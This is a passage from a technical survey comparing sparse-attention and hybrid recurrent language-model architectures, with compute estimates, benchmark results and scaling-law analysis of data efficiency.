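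The hard cases also need long vectors. For vectors of any fixed length d, however sharp the attention, Huang and Chen's algorithm takes about N^(2 − 2/(k+1)) steps, where k is d/2 rounded down. The number of steps grows almost linearly with N for vectors of two or three numbers. For a head with 128 numbers, the exponent is 1.97, which saves about 1.5x at a million tokens, but the overhead omitted from the formula would be many times larger than that saving.

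If a head's queries or keys vary in only a few directions, the problem shrinks to that number of dimensions. With eight dimensions, the exponent is 1.6, which reduces the computation at a million tokens by about 250x before overhead. We can't determine from theory whether trained heads are that simple, because it depends on the models and the text.

Worst-case bounds also cover inputs that nobody would write. The texts that make attention hard are encoded logic puzzles, in which any token might match any other, with no clue in the rest of the text about where to look. In ordinary prose, a pronoun usually refers to something recent, and a question about a contract concerns a few of its clauses. A method that predicts well which tokens matter can skip most comparisons on ordinary prose but still fail on the puzzles.

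A model also doesn't have to reproduce full attention. The theorems apply to computing one particular function, and a model trained from the start with a layer that needs less computation computes a different one. Its predictions may or may not be worse, and the only way to find out is to train it. But no amount of training lets a model copy a text that doesn't fit in its memory, so a layer that must quote reliably from texts of any length needs memory that grows with the text.

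## Sparse attention and the savings at long context

Sparse attention works well only if the tokens it skips would have received almost no weight. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary text. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models on six fiction books and counted how many earlier tokens made up a given share of the attention weight. That number grew more slowly than the length of the text.

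The simplest choice is a fixed window over the latest few thousand tokens, which misses everything further back. Permanently discarding tokens that seem unimportant doesn't work well either. Lufkin and colleagues found that later queries often need tokens that earlier queries ignored, and that over enough queries the needed tokens covered the whole cache. So the model has to keep all the keys and values and choose which ones to use for each new token. According to LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026), the full cache normally has to stay in the GPU's fast memory, so sparse attention saves arithmetic and memory traffic but not memory space.

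### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an influential early design, Native Sparse Attention, in 2025. Each query attends to compressed summaries of distant text, a few selected blocks in full detail, and a window of recent tokens. DeepSeek's later design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, uses a single mechanism that selects individual tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this design, which Zhipu's GLM-5 models also use. For each new token t, a layer does the following.

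1. A small network called the indexer computes a few short query vectors and weights from token t. It has already computed one short key for every earlier token s.
2. It scores every earlier token with I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · k_s), where j runs over the indexer's heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer.
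4. Ordinary attention runs on those tokens, and every head reads the same ones.

The indexer needs little compute because it has few heads, the heads share one key per token, and it can use 8-bit numbers. Ordinary training can't train it to select tokens, since step 3 is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to match the weights that the main attention gives to each token.

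DeepSeek built the sparse model from an existing full-attention model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion with the selection switched on. The sparse model performed about as well as the original on standard tests and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. But it also had 944 billion more tokens of long-text training, so the comparison can't rule out that sparsity reduces quality.

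Attention in step 4 takes the same compute per token however long the text is. In step 2, compute per token grows with the text, because the indexer scores every earlier token for every new one. Reading L tokens therefore takes about L²/2 scores, so total compute still grows quadratically, though with a smaller constant than in full attention. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues estimate in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the indexer takes more FLOPs than the attention step beyond about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as many at one million. They work for a competitor, but Lufkin and colleagues also put indexing at 60% to 90% of the time in such layers near a million tokens.

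These figures imply that DeepSeek's design can reduce FLOPs by at most about 16x compared with full attention on the same compressed vectors. In a text of a million tokens, the average token has about 256 times as many predecessors as the 2,048 it reads. If scoring all of them takes 16 times the FLOPs of reading 2,048, then scoring one token takes about a sixteenth of the FLOPs of reading it. Ordinary heads need roughly a quarter as much arithmetic as full attention on the compressed vectors, so the limit compared with them is nearer 4x, although the indexer's FLOPs run faster because they use 8-bit arithmetic.

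Several groups are trying to lower the constant further. Neighbouring layers tend to select nearly the same tokens, so *IndexCache* (2026) reuses selections across layers. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) still recomputes every selection but lets a layer start its attention with an earlier layer's selection instead of waiting for its own. *AttentionIndex* (2026) replaces the exhaustive scan with an approximate search and measures how many of the true top tokens it recovers.

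### MiniMax Sparse Attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, selects blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). An index branch scores every token and gives each block its highest token score. The layer then runs exact attention over 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. This covers 2,048 tokens, as in DeepSeek's design, but each group of attention heads chooses its own blocks. Blocks also suit GPUs, which read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data.

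To test the design, Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active for each token. Each version was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The first used full attention throughout. The second switched to sparse attention after 40 billion tokens, so it was in effect trained from scratch with sparse attention. The third switched after 2.6 trillion tokens.

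The loss curves of the full-attention model and the sparse model trained from scratch were nearly indistinguishable. On MMLU, the full-attention model scored 67.0, the sparse model trained from scratch 67.2, and the converted model 66.8. On RULER, which tests finding information in long texts, they scored 75.0, 77.5 and 75.7 respectively at 32,000 tokens. After a further 140 billion tokens of long-context training, the converted model scored 72.1 at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. This is the best controlled evidence that sparse attention can match full attention, at least up to that length. The sparse model learned no more from each token, so all of the gain has to come from doing less arithmetic.

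Lai and colleagues give formulas for that arithmetic. Reading N tokens in one layer takes

- full attention: 2·H·d·N²
- sparse attention: G·d·N² + 4·H·d·N·2,048

where H = 64 is the number of heads, G = 4 the number of groups, and d = 128 the length of each key. I have set the index keys to the same length, which reproduces the paper's figure of 28.4x fewer attention FLOPs at one million tokens. The N² term remains, and dividing the two N² terms gives 2H/G = 32x as the most this design can save at any length.

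The savings are smaller for the whole model because everything apart from the comparisons still takes about 12 billion FLOPs per token, at two FLOPs per active parameter. The table adds this to the FLOPs for attention in all 41 layers.

| Context length | Fewer attention FLOPs | Share of sparse attention spent on selection | Fewer FLOPs in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 1.9x | 6% | 1.2x |
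| 131,072 tokens | 16x | 50% | 5.7x |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 28x | 89% | 19x |

At 8,192 tokens, a length typical of the main stage of training, sparse attention saves about as much as a few good speedrun tricks. Measured speedups are also smaller than the reduction in FLOPs. At a million tokens on an Nvidia H800, Lai and colleagues measured reading as 14.2x faster and generation as 7.6x faster than with full attention. Choosing blocks, gathering the queries that attend to each block and balancing the work across the GPU all take time that the formula doesn't include.

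MiniMax then used the design in M3, a model with about 428 billion parameters. The better-known speedups, 9.7x for reading and 15.6x for generation, are also at a million tokens and come from early profiling that VentureBeat reported. They compare M3 with MiniMax's previous generation, M2, which used full attention in every layer and has about 230 billion parameters. The 109-billion-parameter test is a cleaner comparison because M3 and M2 differ in both size and attention design, and MiniMax does not specify whether the times cover attention or the whole model.

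Few users will see a speedup close to 15.6x. In a thread that traeai reposted, MiniMax said attention took about 30% of generation time in the previous model generation and about 5% in M3, but it didn't give a context length. If attention takes 30% of the time, removing it entirely makes generation only 1.4x faster. M3's weights are open and outside software such as vLLM runs it, so anyone with enough GPUs can measure its speed at any context length.

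### Searching a tree of summaries

To avoid the N² term, a model has to find the right tokens without scoring all of them. Lufkin and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Zyphra, do this with a tree. Their method, Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, groups the keys into chunks of, say, four, summarises each chunk, then groups and summarises the summaries in the same way, and so on. With six levels, each summary at the top covers 4,096 tokens. For each query, the model starts at the top, selects the most promising summaries, looks only at what those summaries cover on the level below, and repeats this until it reaches individual tokens.

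The summaries have to predict how much attention a chunk will receive. For a query q and a chunk with keys k₁ to k_C, that depends on

F(q) = log Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

F is convex in q, so its tangents never lie above it. Each tangent is defined by one averaged key and a constant, so evaluating it takes a single dot product. The method stores up to 16 tangents per chunk, at points learned in training, and uses the highest value as its estimate. This estimate can be too low but not too high, so the search may skip a chunk it should have opened.

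At each level, the query keeps the summaries with the highest estimated weight until they hold a share p of the total, such as 95%. The number of branches it opens therefore grows with how much of the text it needs, from one fact to the whole text. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's fixed budgets can't adapt like this.

The conversion takes little training. Zyphra's researchers froze Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which only 10 of 40 layers use full attention, and trained 81,920 new parameters on a billion tokens. With p at 95%, the six-level tree scored 93.3% on RULER at 256,000 tokens, compared with 96.0% for full attention. On mathematics, coding and other long-text tests, the differences from full attention were within noise.

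The speedups are predictions from a performance model, since the researchers did not release optimised software. At 256,000 tokens, the longest length at which they tested quality, the predicted gains for attention are modest. One tree scored 96.4% on RULER with a predicted 1.9x speedup in generation, and a faster tree scored 92.7% with a predicted 2.3x speedup. The model predicts that the method becomes faster than MiniMax's design at about 480,000 tokens, and that at a billion tokens its attention runs 373 to 417 times faster than full attention.

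That last figure assumes a five-level tree with p at 75%. A query that keeps 75% of the estimated weight at every level keeps about 0.75⁵, or 24%, after five levels, against 56% for the two-level tree that the researchers tested with the same p. Heavier pruning, with six levels and p at 70%, cut the model's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, to 44% from 93% with full attention. Raising p as the tree deepens would protect quality, but if p gets too close to one, the search opens everything and the cost becomes quadratic again. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that the right setting depends on how information is spread through very long texts, which they could examine only up to 256,000 tokens.

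### SubQ

Ramirez and colleagues at Subquadratic, a small company, make the most ambitious claim. They report that the selection and reading steps in SubQ 1.1 Small's attention method both take compute proportional to the length of the text, and that the method uses 64.5x fewer attention FLOPs than full attention at a million tokens. The lower bounds on computing attention don't rule this out, but the researchers withhold the mechanism, so outsiders can't check how the selection scales.

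SubQ's reported 64.5x saving at a million tokens corresponds to reading about 16,000 tokens per query. At 12 million tokens, the model is reported to attend to 0.13% of token pairs, which also works out to about 16,000 tokens per query. The 0.13% figure is a 770x reduction, less than the "nearly a 1,000x" in the abstract. In a comparison with DeepSeek's design, the FLOPs listed for SubQ's layer are identical to those for DeepSeek's attention without its indexer, so the resulting 17x advantage at a million tokens leaves out the compute for SubQ's own selection.

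Subquadratic also timed one layer on an H100. The layer processed a million tokens in 0.97 seconds, against 54 seconds for a fast implementation of full attention, a 56x speedup. The timing is more informative than the FLOP count, because any selection step takes time. But the two sets of figures don't seem to describe the same layer. The report counts 252 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for full attention, which would take an H100 over four minutes at its peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second.

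Even taken at face value, the 64.5x reduction applies only to attention. For a dense model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the bound 1 + N/(12d) limits the total saving to 22x at a million tokens, and cutting the compute for comparisons by 64.5x gives a total saving of about 17x. At 128,000 tokens, where Ramirez and colleagues report an 8x reduction in attention FLOPs, the same model would save 2.8x overall.

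Subquadratic started from an existing open-weight model and trained it on roughly another trillion tokens, according to its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). Verdict quotes a former OpenAI researcher who had called SubQ "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune". DeepSeek also started from a trained model, so this is no objection to the attention method, but it means much of SubQ's general ability comes from the original model. The June announcement offered access to selected design partners and did not include the weights. The data company Appen checked the benchmark scores, including retrieval at 12 million tokens, but testing the model's answers can't confirm how its compute grows with context length.

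### What each number covers

A large speedup in attention can produce a much smaller speedup in a whole training run. *Lighthouse Attention*, from the open-model developer Nous Research, tests a method that trains with sparse attention and returns to full attention at the end. It reports an attention pass about 17x faster at 512,000 tokens, but a speedup of only 1.4x to 1.7x for whole training runs at 98,000 tokens. The table separates the headline figures in the same way, by whether they measure attention alone or the whole run.

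| Figure | What it covers | Measured or projected | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax test: 28.4x at 1 million tokens | Attention | FLOP count | From scratch and converted |
| MiniMax test: 14.2x reading, 7.6x generation | Apparently attention | Measured | From scratch and converted |
| M3 against M2: 9.7x reading, 15.6x generation | Not specified | Early profiling of two different models | Not specified |
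| Lighthouse: 1.4x to 1.7x at 98,000 tokens | Whole training run | Measured | From scratch, full attention at the end |
| Zyphra: 373x to 417x at 1 billion tokens | Attention in one layer | Projected | Converted, 1 billion tokens |
| SubQ: 64.5x at 1 million tokens | Attention in one layer | FLOP count | Converted, about 1 trillion tokens |
| SubQ: 56x at 1 million tokens | Attention in one layer | Measured | Converted, about 1 trillion tokens |

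### What retrieval tests leave out

Most of the evidence that sparse models still work at long context comes from retrieval tests. The simplest is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one fact in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to find it. SubQ found 49 of 50 needles at 12 million tokens. With so few samples, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, but the result is strong evidence that its sparse attention can find a distinctive string very far back in the text.

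A needle is also the easiest target for sparse attention, since only one place in the text matters. RULER is broader, with 13 tasks that include following chains of variables and finding the most common words, but it is still easier than real work. Lufkin and colleagues measured the share of text chunks that held 90% of a typical full-attention head's weight at about 64,000 tokens. It was 2.3% on RULER, 11.7% when the model fixed software bugs and 15.0% in fiction. A method that reads only a small part of the text can do well on RULER and still drop material that matters in a codebase.

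The word-counting tasks in RULER are the most demanding because the answer depends on the whole text. SubQ scored 99.1% overall at 128,000 tokens, and most of its errors were in those tasks. Zyphra's method could find a single needle while reading a fraction of a percent of the keys, but it lost accuracy on the common-words task even when it read 10% of them.

A model with a better retrieval score can also be worse at other tasks. Ramirez and colleagues at first used MRCR, another long-context benchmark, to choose between versions of SubQ. They found that the versions with the best scores were often worse at analysing contracts and reasoning about code, and that in some runs raising the score made the model worse at those tasks.

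Nobody has published a controlled comparison at the lengths where the largest speedups apply. MiniMax's matched test of quality stops at 128,000 tokens and Zyphra's at 256,000, while the claimed speedups start at a million. A controlled comparison there would require a full-attention model trained and tested at a million tokens on tasks that depend on many passages at once. By the formula above, that model would use about 19 times as many FLOPs as MiniMax's sparse version for each token it reads.

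## Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with linear recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text. They first attracted interest because they generate text more efficiently, but more recent experiments suggest that they also learn more from each training token.

### The delta rule

The summary is a matrix S that works as a lookup table. Each token supplies a key k, which the layer scales to length one, and a value v. Multiplying S by k returns the value stored under that key. In the simplest linear attention, the layer writes by adding vkᵀ to S, so if two tokens have the same key, the lookup returns the sum of their values.

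With the delta rule, the layer reads the old value, Sk, and writes only the difference between it and the new one:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The layer computes β, the strength of the delta rule's correction, from the token. Suppose values are single numbers, the table holds 5 under some key k, and a new token has the same key and the value 8. Simple addition would change the stored value to 13. The delta rule changes it to 8 if β is 1, and to 6.5 if β is 0.5. Values stored under keys at right angles to k don't change.

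Old content also has to fade, or it gets in the way of new content. Gated DeltaNet adds this decay. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, write the full update as

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and α_t is the share of the table that survives the step. With α_t = 1, this is the first formula multiplied out. An α of 0.99 leaves 37% of the old content after 100 tokens, and an α of 0.999 leaves the same share after 1,000.

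A Gated DeltaNet head computes one α per token, so its whole table fades at the same speed. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot introduced in its Kimi Linear model, computes a separate α for each channel (each number in the key). A head with 96 channels can let some fade within a sentence and keep others for thousands of tokens.

KDA's finer control seems to help. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI team replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 points. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, getting the same loss reduction by scaling up would take about 1.4 times as much compute at 10²² FLOPs, and a smaller increase in smaller runs.

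*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared KDA and Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention in models of about 340 million parameters. After training on 15 billion tokens, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 17.5 with KDA, 18.0 with ordinary attention and 18.3 with Gated DeltaNet. At that size, the recurrent layer beat attention only with KDA's finer decay.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

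The largest public comparison of a hybrid with a closely matched transformer is between Olmo Hybrid, which uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers, and Olmo 3. Besides its gains of about 1.5x on web-text loss and 2x on MMLU, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 on six more benchmarks with 19% to 58% fewer tokens, a gain of 1.2x to 2.4x.

Merrill and colleagues used a newer data mix and a simpler learning-rate schedule than Olmo 3 7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. They report that early test runs on the older mix showed similar trends. Olmo 3 also used sliding-window attention in most of its layers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a hybrid gains over a transformer with full attention in every layer.

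The benchmark scores are mixed, especially on code. The final scores in the table come after two further training stages, the second of which extended the context length.

| Test | Olmo 3, main stage | Olmo Hybrid, main stage | Olmo 3, final | Olmo Hybrid, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Science multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
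| LBPP, a separate code test | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |

On RULER, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens against 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both used the same method for extending the context. Olmo Hybrid's published score of 85.0 comes from a different method that removes the position encoding after the main training. Merrill and colleagues suspect this method suits hybrids because recurrent layers already track order. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

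The hybrid also lost some of its advantage over Olmo 3 in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It still led on MMLU, 73.6 to 69.1, but scored 10.2 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest against Olmo 3's 20.4. The post-training data came mostly from Olmo 3's recipe, which may not suit a hybrid. Rounding errors, which can build up from token to token in the recurrent state, may also have contributed. Turning off a compilation step in the generation software restored the scores but slowed the hybrid from 3,077 to 1,565 tokens per second at a length of 4,000, below Olmo 3's 2,164.

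### What equal exponents mean for headroom

To test whether the gain depends on scale, Merrill and colleagues trained small models under identical conditions, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Each size had five token budgets, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent model. The exponents a and b were statistically indistinguishable across the three.

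With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data coefficient B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. If the irreducible loss is the same for both, a hybrid matches the data penalty of a transformer of equal size with fewer tokens by a factor of

(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

The gain is 1.8x for both a billion tokens and a trillion, because this expression does not include the number of tokens. By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow as compute increases. Switching to a hybrid gives a developer a one-time gain of 1.8x, equal to about six months of progress at 3x a year.

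These runs cannot establish that the exponents are exactly equal. If b were 0.23 for the hybrid and 0.22 for the transformer, the data gain would grow by about 10% with every tenfold increase in tokens. The fit with free exponents gives a range for b of 0.15 to 0.30 for the transformer and 0.18 to 0.27 for the hybrid, so it could not detect a difference this small.

The irreducible loss is a bigger problem for extrapolation. With free exponents, it is 1.60 for the hybrid and 1.65 for the transformer, which, taken at face value, would make the hybrid's advantage grow. With fixed exponents, it is 1.58 and 1.55, which would cancel the advantage at roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs. The ranges for the two models overlap in both cases.

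Merrill and colleagues also project that a hybrid's token savings would rise from 1.3x at 1 billion parameters to 1.9x at 70 billion. Of the six sizes projected, only 3 billion has an uncertainty range entirely above 1x. The 7-billion-parameter runs are better evidence. The formula predicted a loss of 2.142 for Olmo Hybrid, and the trained model reached 2.136.

### Does expressive power explain the gain?

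Merrill and colleagues attribute the gain to expressive power, the range of computations a design can represent. In a shell game, for example, the answer depends on applying a long series of swaps in the right order. Attention can retrieve any swap but is poor at applying them one after another. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track swaps over texts of every length.

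Recurrent layers with the delta rule can keep track of five pointers as they are swapped, but they cannot recall every item in an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid of these layers and attention can do a task that needs both abilities, such as following the swaps and then looking up the list entry that one of the pointers points to. In small models trained on this task, the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the sequences grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse.

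Few sentences on the web resemble a shell game, so the argument needs a link to ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues treat language modelling as a huge collection of separate skills, a few common and most rare. If an architecture can represent a skill, the model learns it after T relevant tokens. If not, the model has to memorise the common cases, which takes a larger number, T′. When the model ends up equally good at both kinds of skill, B is proportional to

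1 + ε((T′/T)^b − 1)

where ε is the share of skills that the architecture cannot represent. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B. The exponent b depends only on how quickly skills become rarer, so it stays the same.

The scaling runs fit this pattern, but any improvement that makes each token more useful by a constant factor would produce the same pattern. The formula also explains the 13% difference in B only if there are many skills the transformer cannot represent. If the hybrid can represent every skill and T′ is ten times T, the transformer must be unable to represent about 20% of them. If T′ is a thousand times T, the share is about 4%. Nobody has measured this share.

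Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers can double the correction, which flips the old content instead of just erasing it and lets them represent swaps reliably. In a more direct test, an ablation removed the doubling, and the hybrid's accuracy on the longest version of the combined task fell to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it made almost no difference on ordinary text. At 1 billion parameters, the average loss on mathematics, code and question answering was 0.667 bits per byte without the doubling and 0.669 with it.

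Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, but point out that the layer might have other expressive advantages even without the doubling. They also found that hybrids built on Mamba-2, a recurrent layer that cannot track state in this way, did worse than the transformer at 1 billion parameters (0.698 against 0.682). That fits the theory, but the real reason could be that Mamba-2 also lacks the delta rule. Greater stability is another possible explanation, because sudden jumps in gradient size became more frequent as training went on for Olmo 3 but not for Olmo Hybrid.

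Siems and colleagues propose Complex KDA, which makes KDA even more expressive. It allows negative values of α, which flip individual channels, and doubles the maximum correction, which at full strength applies a reflection to the table's contents. Two reflections make a rotation, so a single layer can count in cycles or follow shuffles. One-layer Complex KDA models trained on sequences of up to 32 steps could track shuffles of three objects far beyond that length, but KDA variants missing either change could not.

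The added power made no measurable difference to language modelling. After training on 100 billion tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on nine tests, compared with 54.09% for ordinary KDA. The scores were this close even though the model used the new options, negative α and strong corrections, mainly in its first layers. Together with the Olmo ablation, this suggests that the hybrid's gain comes mostly from something other than the ability to track state.

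### When each parameter sees much more data

Siems and colleagues also ran the fullest public comparison of hybrids with transformers that use full attention in every layer. They trained both kinds of model at six matched sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 6 to 50 billion tokens of the same text. They took the batch sizes and learning rates from an earlier group's tuning of transformers, which if anything favours the transformers.

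The table uses the published losses to estimate the gain at each size. It shows how many tokens a hybrid with three KDA layers per attention layer needed to match the loss of a transformer trained on 50 billion tokens. The token counts are interpolated between neighbouring runs.

| Parameters | Transformer's tokens per parameter | Tokens the hybrid needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 1,050 | 31 billion | 1.6x |
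| 124 million | 400 | 28 billion | 1.8x |
| 302 million | 165 | 22 billion | 2.3x |
| 588 million | 85 | 27 billion | 1.8x |
| 983 million | 51 | 27 billion | 1.8x |
| 1.7 billion | 29 | 31 billion | 1.6x |

The gain is close to Olmo Hybrid's and shows no upward trend with size, which supports a constant-factor gain. Siems and colleagues fitted a different formula, in which the hybrid's loss falls somewhat faster as the model grows, but the measured gains do not yet show this.

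The first row matters because developers often over-train small models, as Meta did with LLaMA-3 8B. Earlier work on xLSTM, another recurrent design, found that transformers overtake it when trained on enough data per parameter. Siems and colleagues found no such crossover, but at 47 million parameters the hybrid's lead in loss shrank from 0.034 after 6 billion tokens to 0.024 after 50 billion. A purely recurrent KDA model's lead shrank from 0.022 to 0.007.

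Most of the hybrid's decline seems to come from the loss curves flattening, because extra text barely helps a small model that has already seen so much. Its gain at this size, measured in tokens saved, stayed between about 1.4x and 1.8x from 12 billion tokens onwards. The purely recurrent model's gain was only about 1.2x, so a few attention layers are worth keeping even in a very small model.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

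MiniMax used recurrent layers at scale before most of this evidence existed. Its models MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, an earlier form of linear attention that lacks the delta rule. Its next model, M2, used full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main problem was quality. The hybrid looked as good as full attention in small experiments and on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and the MATH benchmark. At larger scale, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require several linked steps. The team designed cheaper tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. It did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance at a larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

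Checking would have taken a lot of compute. Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy between two models that each get about half the answers right takes around 20,000 answers from each, and an answer to a reasoning problem can run to thousands of tokens. Sun notes the irony that efficient attention is meant to save compute.

Linear attention was also much more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, which caused serious trouble during M1's reinforcement learning. Many linear designs spend so much time moving data that they leave the GPU's arithmetic units idle, even in training.

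Recurrent layers also made caching harder. When many requests begin with the same text, a server can reuse the attention keys and values for the shared part, wherever it ends. A recurrent state summarises all the text up to one point, and the server cannot cut it back to an earlier point. The server can save small snapshots of the state, but it has to recompute everything between the last snapshot before the shared text ends and the end of that text.

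Some of these objections have weakened. Merrill and colleagues stored the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers, which restored their post-trained hybrid's scores with compilation switched back on. Sun also doubted that efficient attention was a good way to save training tokens, but the later experiments with delta-rule hybrids suggest otherwise.

Hybrids' weakness in long reasoning comes partly from how they are trained, at least when they are made from existing transformers. Raje and colleagues replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two trained models with Gated DeltaNet. With the best earlier conversion method, the hybrid averaged only 21.6% on mathematical reasoning. An early mistake alters the recurrent state and so affects every later prediction, but earlier methods never trained the model on its own mistakes. Raje and colleagues trained the hybrid on text it had generated, with the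 original model scoring every token. This raised the average to between 68% and 72%, which is 83% to 93% of the original models' scores.

Hybrids trained from scratch can reason well. Yandex's 80-billion-parameter hybrid solved 96.7% of AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 attempts, as did a smaller hybrid from the Qwen3.5 family. Neither result includes a comparison with a matching full-attention model, so these hybrids could still have a deficit of the kind that MiniMax found. Olmo Hybrid's low AIME scores after post-training suggest that they might.

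MiniMax abandoned full attention again in M3 but chose sparse attention over recurrence.

### Adoption in 2026

Several large developers have nevertheless switched to hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, close to the three-to-one ratio that worked best in Merrill and colleagues' larger ablations. Yandex's model has 36 KDA layers and 12 full-attention layers, and was trained from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens. Siems and colleagues list Upstage, inclusionAI and Z.ai (Zhipu) as other adopters of KDA. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses Mamba-2 in 85% of its layers.

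Adoption of hybrids is only indirect evidence that they train more efficiently, because they also save memory. With attention in a quarter of the layers, the key-value cache is about a quarter as large, which may be enough reason to switch even if the model learns no faster. Moonshot's 2.5x gain for K3 over K2 doesn't isolate the effect of the hybrid design either, because it includes better data and other changes to the architecture.

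The saving in arithmetic is limited because the remaining attention layers still compare every pair of tokens. For a dense model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, removing the comparisons from three quarters of the layers gives a speedup of about 2.2x at 131,072 tokens and 3.5x at a million, ignoring the recurrent layers' small overhead, and the speedup can never exceed 4x. A larger speedup requires using fewer attention layers or making the remaining ones sparse.

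The Yandex team measured how much a developer can still gain after switching to a hybrid. It trained a series of models on 2 trillion tokens each, starting from the design of Qwen3-Next, an earlier Alibaba hybrid that uses Gated DeltaNet. Better data raised the average score across knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning tests from 63.0 to 67.0. Architectural changes, including KDA and attention residuals, raised it to 68.6, and better training settings raised it to 69.1. The new architecture helped most in programming and reasoning, while the mathematics average fell from 72.8 to 72.1.

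## How much more could be learned from the same data

The Yandex series kept the number of training tokens fixed, so it measured data efficiency. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures it in "effective tokens", the amount of fresh text that would give the same performance in one pass. The gain is the number of effective tokens divided by the number of tokens the model actually had.

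If two methods use the same FLOPs per token, data efficiency and compute efficiency improve by the same factor. This was roughly true of Olmo Hybrid's 35% saving. The two differ when one method does more work on each token. For example, a model that reads the same text ten times uses ten times the FLOPs and no extra text. Many developers may want that trade, because the same paper describes a typical shortage in frontier training as having a tenth of the text that the scaling law calls for.

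### What the floor leaves to save

With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the scaling law's penalty for finite text, B/D^b, is 0.085 at a trillion tokens. Unlimited text would lower the loss by at most that amount, because E and the penalty for a finite model would remain.

Suppose a new method lowers B by 20% and the model stays the same size. It matches the old method's loss with D′ tokens, where 0.8B/D′^b = B/D^b, so

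D/D′ = (1/0.8)^(1/0.366) ≈ 1.84

The method saves 46% of the tokens at any scale. But the same 20% improvement lowers the loss by 0.091 at 10 billion tokens and by only 0.007 at 10 trillion, so near the floor, a small error in the estimate of the floor, E, can be larger than the gain. The table shows how the saving changes if the new method's floor is 0.01 higher or lower than the old one's.

| Tokens the old method uses | Data penalty | Saving, same floor | Saving, floor 0.01 higher | Saving, floor 0.01 lower |
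|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.456 | 1.8x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 1.8x | 1.3x | 2.5x |
| 10 trillion | 0.036 | 1.8x | 0.8x | 3.6x |

Nobody knows E to within 0.01. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) fitted the formula to four transformer variants on the same text and got values of E between 1.56 and 1.69. Fitting all the variants together gave 1.57, and leaving out the larger runs raised that estimate to 1.85. A token saving measured in small models is therefore a weak guide to the saving at a trillion tokens.

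### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The speedrun sets a target loss, and the fastest run to reach it wins. In the Slowrun, which the research group Q Labs started in early 2026, contestants train on a fixed set of 100 million tokens from FineWeb, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The main setting has no limit on compute. SourcePulse's *slowrun*, a summary of the contest's code repository, lists a starting baseline of 3.402 and three tracks with different compute budgets.

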